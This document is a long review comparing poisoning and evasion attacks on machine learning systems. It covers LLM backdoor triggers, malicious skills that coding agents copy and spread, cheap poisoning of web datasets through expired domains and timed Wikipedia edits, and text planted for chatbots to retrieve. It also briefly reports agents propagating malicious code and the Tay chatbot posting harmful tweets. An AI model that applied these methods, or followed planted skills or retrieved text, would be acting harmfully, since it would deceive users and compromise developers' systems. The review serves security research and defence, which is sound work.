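| Weaken a preference without reversing it | Confidence reduction | Some sampled answers change anyway |
| Write gibberish | Misclassification | The attacker has chosen a kind of output, though not the exact text |
| Run one fixed command | Targeted misclassification | The input must contain the trigger |
| Give a chosen false answer to one question | Source/target misclassification | The question can have many wordings |
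| Answer in German | Targeted misclassification | Any German text will do |
| Repeat the prompt | None | The desired output is different for every input |
| Comply with harmful requests | None | The attacker wants a useful answer, which also differs for every request |

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 papers and also concludes that the categories "targeted" and "untargeted" are not enough for text. It distinguishes concrete tasks, such as inserting a certain word, from "meta-tasks", in which the output must have some property, such as containing an insult. A function scores the output from 0 to 1, so an attack can partly succeed.

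Where the objectives match, the evidence gives some support to the published order. Making a model output gibberish took less poison than making it output a fixed command. In an image classifier, a backdoor that produces a chosen label does not necessarily need more poison than one that produces any wrong label. But a command is longer and more exact than a label, and the model has to produce it during a task for which clean post-training has taught it other commands.

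The order doesn't show where prompt extraction or jailbreaking belongs. These experiments also don't show how much poison an attacker needs to indiscriminately poison a language model. That goal required the most poison in the theorems and in the comparable CIFAR-10 experiments.

### Correct and incorrect labels

Attackers usually need less poisoned data when its labels are wrong than when they are correct, as in clean-label poisoning. Fendley and colleagues cite one attack that reached a 90% success rate by poisoning 0.145% of a dataset with wrong labels, but needed 1.5% with correct ones. Both figures come from the same 2023 study, so they are easier to compare than most, but other attacks may not show the same tenfold gap. If an attacker can poison only a fixed amount of data, the choice of label can matter as much as the choice of goal.

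Web text used in pretraining has no separate labels, since the model learns to predict the next piece of text. An attacker still has to choose between conspicuous and inconspicuous poison, and the conspicuous kind did worse when Hu and colleagues compared them. Their conspicuous poison was sample conversations in which an assistant obeys the trigger, and their inconspicuous poison was ordinary-looking documents that state the rule as a fact. For the file-path trigger and the 4-billion-parameter model, the conversations had a success rate of 3.2% and the documents 92.7%. They suggest that clean post-training easily overwrites a pattern of replies but leaves a learned "fact" intact.

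### Poisoned skills

Some coding agents keep a library of small programs, called skills, which they consult when they write new ones. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted malicious skills in such a library. Unlike the poisoning described so far, this attack never changes the model's parameters. The agent reads the malicious code at the time of use, as it would in an evasion attack, but then copies it into new skills, which it saves for later tasks.

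Wu and colleagues added eight malicious skills to a library of 232 harmless ones and tested six models on 153 programming tasks. They compared a generic attack, whose skills had descriptions broad enough to match many tasks, with an attack on one type of task, such as reading configuration files. Both attacks used the same code, and only the skills' names and descriptions differed.

| Attack | Tasks | Share of tasks on which the agent copied the malicious code |
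|---|---|---|
| Generic | 153 | 20.3–41.8%, depending on the model |
| Task-specific, three types combined | 85 | 35.3–63.5% |

The ranges don't show exactly how much the specific descriptions helped, because the generic attack covered a broader set of tasks. The highest task-specific rate, 86.7%, comes from only 15 tasks, and harmless versions of the same skills scored 46.7% on those. Even so, the more specific attack succeeded more often without more planted skills.

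With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the generic attack still succeeded on more tasks, 64 of 153 (42%), while the skills aimed at configuration files succeeded on 21 of 38 (55%). Which attack looks easier depends on whether the attacker wants to affect one type of task or as many tasks as possible, much as with instance-targeted and indiscriminate poisoning.

In an agent's skill library, the share of malicious skills matters as well as their number. When Wu and colleagues kept the eight malicious skills and cut the harmless ones from 232 to 64, the attack's success rate with DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 41.8% to 60.1%. The agent retrieves only the five skills that best match each task, so harmless skills can displace malicious ones. Clean documents in pretraining don't displace a trigger in this way. Adding more malicious skills hardly helped once they were common enough to be retrieved for most tasks. Doubling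 them from eight to sixteen in the full library raised the success rate only from 41.8% to 43.1%.

The attacker also doesn't have to supply all the poison. In the generic attack, the agents' own copies increased the number of malicious skills from 8 to between 39 and 72. In a longer test, Wu and colleagues removed the original eight after the first round. Three of the six models stopped spreading the code or spread it less and less, but Qwen3-Coder-Next was still copying it on 68% of tasks five rounds later.

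## Experiments that compare the two attacks directly

The saliency-map attack, an evasion attack, succeeded in 97% of attempts on handwritten digits, and gradient matching, a poisoning attack, succeeded in 79% of attempts on photographs of planes. The datasets, the networks, the attackers' knowledge and the units used to measure the attacker's effort all differ, so the higher rate doesn't show that evasion is easier. The evasion attacker altered pixels in one digit, while the poisoning attacker altered 500 training photographs.

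Results can be hard to compare even within one type of attack. For *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran over 453,000 experiments on graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as accounts on a social platform, partly from the links between them. They found that earlier papers often tested new attacks under more favourable conditions than older attacks, and that the usual way of choosing targets left out many nodes with a lot of links, which are the hardest to attack. Xu and colleagues raise a similar objection to average success rates in targeted poisoning, which depend on the mix of easy and hard targets. They want evaluators to report success on the hardest targets.

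A few studies avoid some of these problems by putting both attacks into one framework.

### The FAIL model

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, describe an attacker of either kind along four dimensions, whose initials give the model its name:

- Features: which of the input's features the attacker knows. A malware detector may use a file's reputation score, for example, which outsiders never see.
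- Algorithm: how much the attacker knows about the learning method and the trained parameters.
- Instances: which of the labelled training examples the attacker has.
- Leverage: which features the attacker can change. The author of an Android app can add a permission request but can't edit the app's reputation.

The first three dimensions describe what the attacker knows, and the fourth describes what the attacker can control. Earlier experiments on transfer mostly varied the algorithm. Suciu and colleagues point out that security companies tend to rely on secret features rather than a secret algorithm, so those experiments tested a kind of secrecy that matters less in practice.

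### How StingRay works

StingRay is the clean-label poisoning attack that Suciu and colleagues built to test the model. It aims at one chosen input and one chosen wrong answer. Suppose an attacker has written a malicious Android app and wants a detector to pass it as benign. The attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker trains a surrogate detector on whatever data they have.
2. They pick a harmless app that resembles the malicious one.
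3. They copy a few of the malicious app's features into it, such as a request to read the state of the Wi-Fi connection.
4. They discard the result if it does too much damage to the surrogate's other answers.
5. They add it to the poison, retrain the surrogate and repeat until the surrogate passes the malicious app or the poison budget runs out.
6. They check the surrogate's overall performance and call off the attack if it has fallen too far.

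Each poisoned app contains a different small set of the target's features, so none looks very suspicious. Training on all of them leads the detector to associate those features with benign software.

The attacker doesn't control the labels, so the plan fails if the developers recognise the altered apps as malicious. Suciu and colleagues tested this by building thousands of such apps and submitting them to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. Of 11,847 apps made from originals that VirusTotal still considered benign, 89% kept a benign label.

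For images, Suciu and colleagues created the poison by adapting the saliency-map attack, which is an evasion method. The attacker alters photographs from the wrong class in much the same way as in feature collision.

### What happens when the attacker knows less

Suciu and colleagues tested the saliency-map attack on handwritten digits and StingRay on CIFAR-10 photographs and Android malware, restricting one dimension at a time. The table gives the share of all attempts that worked on the victim, including those the attacker would have called off after a failure on the surrogate. Cells with several figures show results for different versions of the restriction.

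| What the attacker lacks | Evasion, digits | StingRay, photographs | StingRay, malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 74% | 50% |
| Knowledge of some features | 3%, 7% | 67%, 74% | 5%, 13% |
| The exact algorithm or its settings | 10%, 20% | 68%, 72% | 42%, 48% |
| Part of the training set | 18% | 76% | 27% |
| Part or all of the training set, with similar data in its place | 18%, 19% | 74%, 68% | 24%, 39% |
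| Control of some features | 4%, 34%, 80% | 72%, 76%, 79% | 32% |

To hide some of an image's features from the attacker, the researchers cropped a three- or six-pixel frame from the attacker's copies and restored it before testing the attacks on the victim model. Evasion's success rate fell from 80% to 3% and 7%, while the poisoning attack StingRay lost at most seven percentage points. The evasion attackers would not have noticed the drop, because their attack still appeared to work 67% and 86% of the time on their own surrogate models.

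These two columns don't show that poisoning in general loses less effectiveness than evasion when the attacker knows less about the target. The evasion tests used handwritten digits and the poisoning tests used colour photographs, with different networks. The saliency-map attack also stops as soon as the surrogate misclassifies the image, and Carlini and Wagner found that images misclassified with higher confidence transfer much better.

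The set-up also made the attack easier for StingRay. The chosen wrong answer was always the network's second guess, which is probably easy to reach. The attacker updated a network that had already finished its ordinary training, using batches of 32 images of which at least four were poisoned. An average of 16 poisoned images was enough under those conditions, but that figure is not comparable with the 500 that Xu and colleagues scattered through a training set of 50,000.

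The malware results are the best reason for caution. Hiding features from the attacker cut StingRay's success against the malware detector from 50% to 5% and 13%, a drop almost as severe as the one for evasion on digits. A surrogate trained on only 20% or 60% of the features is a poor match for the real detector, so poison that works on the surrogate usually fails on the detector. Whether secrecy protects a system seems to depend at least as much on the data and the model as on the type of attack. Suciu and colleagues did not run the evasion attack on the malware detector, so they have no dataset on which to compare the two attacks.

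The attacker's control over the features also had a large effect in two other applications, both attacked only by poisoning. One uses Twitter posts and public databases to predict which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit. An attacker can post tweets but can't change the databases, and StingRay succeeded 6% of the time. The other predicts data breaches at companies. StingRay succeeded there 63% or 5% of the time, depending on how many of the features the attacker could influence.

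### What each attack costs in side effects

An evasion attack doesn't change the model's other answers. StingRay, a poisoning attack, reduced the image classifier's accuracy to 97% of its original 78% when the attacker had full knowledge. Changing one answer therefore caused about 230 additional mistakes per 10,000 images. Most attackers would prefer to avoid these mistakes because a developer might notice them. The network made them on images similar to the target, which it also began to assign to the attacker's class. The malware detector kept 99% of its performance.

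Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, put this difference into one formula. The attacker wants the model with parameters $\theta$ to give a chosen wrong answer on an input $x$, and minimises

$$\ell(x;\theta) + \lambda\,\ell_f(x) + \nu\,\ell_s(\theta)$$

The first term measures how far the model is from giving that answer. The second, $\ell_f$, measures the visible change to the input, and the third, $\ell_s$, measures the change in the model's answers to other inputs. The weights $\lambda$ and $\nu$ set how much the attacker cares about keeping each change small. An evasion attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and is penalized only for $\ell_f$, while a poisoner keeps $x$ fixed and is penalized only for $\ell_s$.

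Pang and colleagues ran both attacks on the same models and the same 1,000 inputs, each with a random wrong class as its target, so the goal was source/target misclassification in both cases. When the attack had to make the model at least 90% confident in the wrong class, poisoning lowered accuracy on other inputs by 0.12% on CIFAR-10, 0.27% on road signs, 1.62% on pictures of skin lesions and 3.83% on a 20-class subset of ImageNet. These losses are small, but the attacker in this study retrains the model and can correct for side effects, which an outsider who only contributes data cannot do.

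### One optimisation problem for both attacks

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), Demontis, Melis and colleagues write evasion and poisoning as the same problem:

$$x^\star \in \arg\max_{x' \in \Phi(x)} \mathcal{A}(x', y, \kappa)$$

The attacker starts from an example $x$ with label $y$ and may change it only as $\Phi(x)$ allows. The attacker's knowledge is $\kappa$, and $\mathcal{A}$ measures the damage. In evasion, $\mathcal{A}$ is the model's loss on the altered example. In poisoning, it is the loss on clean validation data after the model has trained on the altered example. One algorithm solves both problems by repeatedly moving the example in the direction that increases the damage, but in poisoning each step has to account for retraining.

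The shared form allowed Demontis and colleagues to derive what makes an attack transfer from a surrogate to another model. For a small change of straight-line size $\varepsilon$, the victim's loss rises by approximately

$$\Delta \ell = \varepsilon \cdot S \cdot R$$

$S$ is the size of the victim's input gradient, which is how steeply its loss rises as the input changes. $R$ is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's, which measures how well the two align. If $S$ is 4 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, an attacker with full knowledge has an $R$ of 1 and raises the loss by 2, while an attacker using a surrogate with an $R$ of 0.3 raises it by 0.6.

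The third quantity, $V$, measures how much the surrogate's loss varies when the attacker trains the surrogate on different samples of the same kind of data. If the loss varies a lot, the attacker may be exploiting a quirk that other models don't share. For poisoning, the same three quantities apply, with the validation loss in place of the loss on the altered input.

Demontis and colleagues tested evasion on handwritten 8s and 9s and on Android malware, and poisoning on the same digits and on photographs of faces. Simpler models, trained with a heavier penalty for complexity, resisted both attacks better than complex models of the same type. Gradient alignment also predicted how well both attacks transferred from one model to another.

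The best surrogate for evasion was usually a simple model, whatever the victim was, while the best surrogate for poisoning was generally about as complex as the victim. A poisoner therefore benefits from finding out how the victim's developers configured training. The variability of the surrogate's loss also mattered less for poisoning, and with support vector machines, surrogates with more variable loss produced more effective poisoning attacks.

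Some models resisted one attack much better than the other. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were quite robust to poisoning but easy to evade on digits. For example, one tree classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Random forests resisted evasion much better on malware, where the attacker could change only a few features, because a few changes rarely affect every tree.

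Evasion needed very little knowledge in these experiments. Surrogates trained on a fifth as much data as the victim, with no shared examples and no queries to the victim, worked about as well as surrogates trained on the full amount. Suciu and colleagues had found that evasion's success rate dropped to 18% when the attacker was missing part of the training set. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Demontis and colleagues used all the distortion allowed to make the wrong answer as confident as possible, whereas the saliency-map attack that Suciu and colleagues used stops at the first wrong answer.

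In some cases, poison made on a surrogate did more damage than poison made with full knowledge of the victim. This happened because the search method can find a better solution on a smoother model. The result doesn't violate the knowledge axis in the published charts, since an attacker with full knowledge could train the same smoother surrogate and do at least as well.

All of these tests had two classes, so they can't show whether causing a chosen error is harder than causing any error. The poisoning attacks were indiscriminate and added up to 125 poisoned digits to 500 clean training digits. Demontis and colleagues call transferable poisoning attacks on overall accuracy "much more challenging" than attacks on a few chosen inputs, which have a more modest aim. This is a judgement, but it agrees with the theorems and the CIFAR-10 experiments.

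### The same change used for both attacks

Graphs allow an unusually close comparison because a graph neural network often trains on the same graph whose nodes it later classifies, so one change to a link can serve as either attack. Ngo and colleagues let the attacker add or remove a single link to make the model misclassify a given node, and any wrong class counted as a success. They tested the trained model on the altered graph, which is evasion, then retrained it on that graph and tested it again, which is poisoning.

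The table shows the share of target nodes that a standard graph neural network misclassified on Cora, a network of scientific papers and their citations.

| Attack method | Before retraining (evasion) | After retraining (poisoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline without gradients | 13.2% | 15.5% |
| SGA | 26.3% | 29.3% |
| FGA | 27.9% | 30.0% |
| GOttack | 28.5% | 33.3% |
| PGD | 29.3% | 31.7% |
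| Nettack | 29.6% | 33.5% |
| PR-BCD | 32.1% | 32.8% |

Poisoning did slightly better with every method, but the differences are mostly within the variation between runs. Retraining alone could also account for some of them, because the targets were nodes that the first model classified correctly, some only just, and a retrained model may get a few of those wrong without any attack. The safest conclusion is that the two attacks were about equally difficult when the change, the target and the budget were the same. With GNNGuard, a model built to resist such attacks, the success rates of both attacks fell to about 10% or less.

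*Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) varied the number of nodes the attacker had to affect, with a budget of changes equal to 5% of the links. As the number of nodes grew, evasion became considerably harder. Poisoning also became harder, but much less so, especially on PubMed, a larger citation network. The model there had only 20 labelled nodes per class to learn from, and a poisoner who interferes with those can affect its answers everywhere, while an evader has to divide the same budget among all the targets. These results are direct evidence that which attack is easier can depend on how many inputs the attacker wants to affect.

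However, a change made for one attack does not always work for the other. Kozák and Jureček (2025), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, altered Windows programs to fool malware detectors and then used the same files as training data. The malicious files made with one method evaded a detector based on decision trees 75% of the time. When such files made up 10% of the training data for a detector of the same type, its detection rate fell only from 62.4% to 60.4%. Across all eight sets of malicious files and eight sets of harmless ones, the detection rate after poisoning ranged from 59.6% to 63.8%, so a few sets slightly improved detection.

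Poisoning looks very weak here, but nobody had designed these files as poison. Kozák and Jureček also mention that many of them targeted a different type of detector. They add that the small training set made the detector poor even before the poisoning, which made any damage harder to see. The experiment mainly shows that an attacker can't rely on evasion files to work as poison.

### Models that learn from examples at the time of use

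Some newer models make it hard to tell evasion from poisoning. A tabular foundation model has already been trained on a huge number of tables. To classify a new row, such as a record of network traffic, it takes a set of labelled rows as input along with the new one and predicts the label from them. Its parameters never change. The labelled rows, called the context, serve as a training set but are supplied when the model is used.

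An attacker who alters the context changes the input to a trained model, as in evasion, but the altered rows carry labels and influence the answers to other rows, as in poisoning. This attack is much less laborious than poisoning training data, because an attacker with a copy of the model can test a batch of altered rows by running the model once, without any training. The effect lasts only as long as the altered rows stay in the context.

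Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) compared such context poisoning with ordinary evasion in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*. They tested two tabular models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, on two collections of benign and malicious network traffic. Each run had 2,000 context rows and 1,000 test rows, and they repeated every setting five times. The table gives results for one collection, CIC-IDS2017, on which both models normally classify more than 99% of rows correctly.

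| Attack | Measure | TabPFN-2.5 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 20% setting | Accuracy | 98.9% | 88.2% |
| Backdoor in 0.5% of context rows | Malicious rows with the trigger that pass as benign | 95.9% | 99.7% |
| Choosing 20% of the context from genuine rows near the other class | Accuracy | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Evasion, at the most effective size of change | Advantage over random noise | 38.0 points | 35.1 points |

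Ten poisoned rows were enough for the backdoor. An attacker who could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows entered the context had no measurable effect, though Nassiri and colleagues tested only one way of choosing them. Wrong labels without a trigger did little damage until they were very common. The three attacks rank in the same order as in the earlier results for trained classifiers.

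For evasion, Nassiri and colleagues included a control that few studies have. They also changed each row at random, within the same limit as the attack, and counted how often the model's answer changed. With changes of up to 0.05 standard deviations per feature, the attack on TabICL changed the answer 35.1 percentage points more often than random noise did. With changes of up to 0.5 standard deviations, the difference was only 0.6 points. A high evasion rate at that size is therefore weak evidence of the attacker's skill. The defender still has reason to worry, since an attacker who can succeed with random noise needs no surrogate model and no queries.

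The pattern was different on the other collection, N-BaIoT, which contains traffic from infected household devices. Evasion's advantage over noise on TabICL grew there from 0.1 points at the smallest change to 51.4 points at the largest. Evasion also worked on XGBoost, a conventional model based on decision trees, with an advantage of up to 38.5 points on the first collection and 52.0 on the second. The backdoor never worked on XGBoost, but only because XGBoost was trained on clean data and never received the poisoned context.

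The backdoor attacker had access to the context and could also change the test row much more than the evasion attacker could. The backdoor's trigger set certain features to ten standard deviations from their average, while the evasion attacker could move a feature by at most half a standard deviation. The backdoor's near-perfect scores therefore do not prove that poisoning is the easier attack on these models. Neither attacker had to keep features to values that real network traffic could have.

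### Whether the attacker can touch the input

The clearest difference between the attacks is whether the attacker needs to control the input that the model is supposed to get wrong. Evasion requires changing that input. Suciu and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants a malware detector to block a competitor's harmless app. The developer can't edit the competitor's app, so evasion is impossible, however weak the detector is. With instance-targeted poisoning, the developer leaves the app alone and changes what the detector learns about apps like it. The developer must still be able to read the app's features, because the poison has to resemble them.

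A malware author is in the opposite position. They control their own file completely and can alter it immediately, without getting anything into a training set or waiting for the developers to retrain. Poisoning could also get the file past the detector, but evasion is more direct and leaves no damage elsewhere for the developers to find. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing the risk of attacks on machine learning, also distinguishes the attacks by the access they require, listing manipulation of the training data for targeted poisoning and digital or physical delivery of the attack for evasion.

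An attacker who can reach a stop sign can carry out an evasion attack by putting stickers on it. An attacker who can't reach the sign, but has a picture of it and can add photographs to the training data, has to use instance-targeted poisoning. A backdoor requires access to both the sign and the training data, so it is a poor choice for attacking a single sign but a good one for an attacker who expects to place the trigger many times.

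The rule is weaker for linked data. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018) describes "influencer attacks", which change the model's prediction for a node by altering only other nodes. An attacker could in principle make a model misclassify someone's account by changing the accounts around it, without touching the account itself or the model's training. An attacker could use the context of a tabular model in a similar way. In these systems, an attacker at the time of use needs control of something the model uses to make its prediction, which may not be the input it is classifying.

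An attacker with access to both the model and the input can combine evasion and poisoning. In road-sign experiments by Pang and colleagues, adding just 5% of the input change needed for evasion alone cut the side effects of poisoning by nearly half. In their skin-lesion experiments, they limited the input change from evasion and the side effects of poisoning to about a fifth of their full levels. The model then assigned the wrong diagnosis a probability of about 25% under evasion alone, about 40% under poisoning alone, and above 80% under both.

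## Attacks on deployed systems, the price of access and what practitioners report

Most experiments give the attacker free access to the training data or the model, but outside the laboratory an attacker has to find or buy it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked out what it would cost to get poisoned examples into ten popular datasets taken from the web.

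### Buying part of a dataset

Many image datasets are published as lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, has about 400 million addresses with a caption for each, and developers who want to train on it have to download the pictures themselves. The publishers don't distribute the images because of storage costs, privacy and copyright.

Years can pass between the publication of a list of image addresses and a developer's download of the images. In that time some of the domain names expire, and anyone who buys one can put any picture at the listed address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the developer downloads something different from what the publisher saw.

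In 2022, they looked up every domain in the datasets and priced the expired ones that were for sale. For no more than $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of each dataset. In LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. The table shows what $1,000 would buy in five of the datasets. The figures in the last two columns are minimums.

| Dataset | Released | Images | Share on expired domains | Share available for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
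|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |

The paper's text gives a slightly higher range for $1,000, from 0.02% to 0.79%. Older datasets are generally easier to poison because more of their domains have expired. But COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day of its release because its publishers had taken nearly a year to collect it.

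To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They served no images, so they did no harm.

Someone who buys a domain controls the images on it but not their captions in the dataset. An attacker who wants a model to give a specific wrong label therefore has to buy domains whose images already have captions containing that label. Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, on domains that cost $1,000 in total. The model they trained on this copy gave a chosen image the intended wrong label 60% of the time. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter classify a chosen image as unsafe and succeeded in over 90% of attempts.

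Expired domains are much less useful for lowering a model's overall accuracy. An attacker who bought every expired domain in LAION-400M would control 0.71% of the images. Under Kearns and Li's bound, that share can force an error of only about 0.7% on a good learner. It is also well below the 3% that Lu and colleagues used to damage image classifiers.

### Editing Wikipedia just before someone copies it

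Wikipedia asks developers not to scrape its live pages and instead publishes a copy of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Anyone can edit an article, but volunteers usually undo malicious edits within minutes, so one made at a random time will probably not reach the copy. In what Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits the article just before the copying program gets to it, so the copy keeps the edit even if volunteers later undo it.

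The copying takes nearly a day and goes through the articles in a fixed order, at about the same speed each time. The attacker can therefore predict when the program will reach article $i$:

$$\hat{t}_i = t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

Here $t_0$ is the time at which the current copy starts, and the term in brackets is how long the program took to reach the same article last time. If the program reached the article on stop signs five hours after the start last time, the attacker expects it to do so again. Most predictions were right to within about 30 minutes.

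Carlini and colleagues combined these errors with 18 months of records of how quickly volunteers undo edits. They estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits would end up in the copy. Across the 35 other language editions they studied, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

These are estimates, because the researchers considered it unethical to make malicious edits. The estimates also don't account for Wikipedia's limits on how fast a user can edit or its bans on abusive addresses. The gibberish backdoor worked with 250 poisoned documents. At a success rate of 6.5%, an attacker would need about 3,850 edits to get that many poisoned articles into one copy. The edits are free, but an attacker who made thousands in a day would probably lose access before finishing. Choosing rarely read articles or trying the same article several times would improve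 the odds.

### What has changed since

Carlini and colleagues told the publishers of all ten datasets about the problem. Six now publish a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if anyone alters the image. The researchers also added an option to img2dataset, the most popular tool for downloading such datasets, that checks these hashes and discards any image that doesn't match.

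The hash check also discards many harmless images, because websites resize and recompress them. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. Three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) had no hashes.

For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back for about a day so trusted moderators can remove malicious edits. The organisation behind Wikipedia acknowledged the weakness. Neither remedy works for general collections of web pages such as Common Crawl, which have no moderators and no trusted original to compare with.

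### What it costs to evade a deployed model

Prices for evasion are much harder to find. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the papers published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of the 88 on adversarial machine learning, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attackers' working time. Most attack papers counted queries.

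A 2021 contest shows why working time matters. Participants had to get phishing pages past a detector they could only query, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. But the winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first, so the team with the fewest queries may well have spent the most time.

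In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who build AI systems how many queries an outsider could send to theirs.

| Queries allowed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |
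| No answer | 19.1% |

Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with black-box evasion papers, most of which used attacks that needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Such attacks would be possible on at most about 29% of the systems. An attack that needed 10,000 queries, the limit Zheng and colleagues used in the laboratory, would be possible on fewer.

The same survey shows how often outsiders have the access that evasion and poisoning require. About 35% of respondents let outsiders submit inputs without giving them the model, which is enough for some form of black-box evasion. Only 4.1% gave outsiders both the model and the ability to submit inputs, which white-box evasion requires. Outsiders had access to training data in 6.6% of cases, and to both training data and inputs, which a backdoor requires, in 4.7%.

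Poisoning is probably possible more often than these figures suggest, because an attacker can tamper with data before a company collects it. Among respondents who kept their training data closed, 10% took more than three quarters of it from public sources, but 47% used no public data. Nearly half of all respondents fine-tuned models from other organisations, which gives an attacker another way to poison a system.

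A query limit is only one of the obstacles to evasion. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers, and the attacker has to get past every one. The first layers block attacks that involve many attempts, and the system doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer can't easily tell which change to a message helped. If the company bans the account, the spammer has to start again with another.

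Some systems accept no queries from outsiders. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives the example of network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in a company's traffic. Their input features also depend on one another, so an attacker often can't change one without changing others. An attacker who puts stickers on a road sign has to travel to it and avoid being seen, so testing thousands of versions would be very slow.

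### Recorded attacks on filters, scanners and chatbots

Many well-known "real-world" attacks are demonstrations. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It points out that academics carried out some of them without malice and that others would not have achieved anything a real attacker wanted.

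One of the best-known malware-scanner bypasses was also a demonstration. In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber found that appending text from a harmless program could get malicious files past Cylance's AI-based scanner. This evasion attack needed no gradients, but the researchers had to study the product closely to find it.

Elie Bursztein of Google wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large-scale attempts in a few months to poison Gmail's filter by reporting spam as legitimate mail. A filter that learns from such reports could start to let similar spam through.

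The VirusTotal case, which MITRE ATLAS lists as poisoning, is less clear. Someone used a program to generate many variants of one ransomware file and uploaded them to VirusTotal, a file-scanning service. Some variants wouldn't run, but security products still classified them as that ransomware. A detector trained on such files could learn the wrong features. The uploader's motive and the damage, if any, are uncertain.

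Similar damage can happen by accident. In another survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a respondent described a malware detector that got worse after one malware family became too common in its training data. The respondent blamed a badly configured filter.

The most famous case of poisoning is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bot learned from its conversations, users sent it abusive messages, and within 24 hours it was posting harmful tweets. Some of the tweets didn't depend on learning, because users could tell the bot to repeat their words. Tay's attackers wanted almost any kind of offensive output, which doesn't match any of the four goals.

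### Text planted for chatbots to find

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. An attacker who wants to change an answer can publish a page for the chatbot to find. This resembles evasion because the model's parameters stay the same, though news reports often call it poisoning. Unlike most evasion attackers, this attacker does not alter the user's question.

Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) describes a business built on this. On 15 March 2026, China's consumer rights day, an exposé revealed that companies were publishing fake reviews and inventing experts to get products into chatbots' answers. Chatbots recommended a smart wristband that didn't exist.

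The trade calls its work generative engine optimisation, or GEO, after search engine optimisation, the practice of improving a site's position in search results. According to an industry representative interviewed by the newspaper, a provider chooses the chatbots and questions that matter to the client, publishes articles that answer those questions, and then asks the chatbots again. The provider has delivered its basic service if the brand now appears in answers that didn't mention it before.

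Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, told the newspaper that two effects of false text should be distinguished. It can affect what a model learns in training or the material the model collects when answering. He compared the second to giving the model a reading room that someone has tampered with.

Other cases have followed the same pattern. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites in about a third of its tests. *Чат-ботам готовят «нужную» картину мира* (Antipov, August 2026) reported that Israel was paying for content designed for AI systems to read and cite. *Хакеры взломали ИИ-поиск* (Antipov, August 2026) described a GEO method that doubled the chance of phishing links appearing in ChatGPT's answers.

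Scam shops also reach chatbots' answers, although their owners may not always intend this. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports a test that asked chatbots about 151 brands. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it and 9% warned against it. The article also mentions a BBC journalist who got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a champion hot dog eater.

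It can be hard to tell from an AI system's answer whether a false claim came from poisoned training data or from retrieval. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes r/poison, a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that discusses poisoning the data AI companies collect. DuckDuckGo's AI search summary once included the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Since a search summary draws on pages the search engine has just found, the claim probably got there through retrieval, even if the people who wrote it were aiming at training data.

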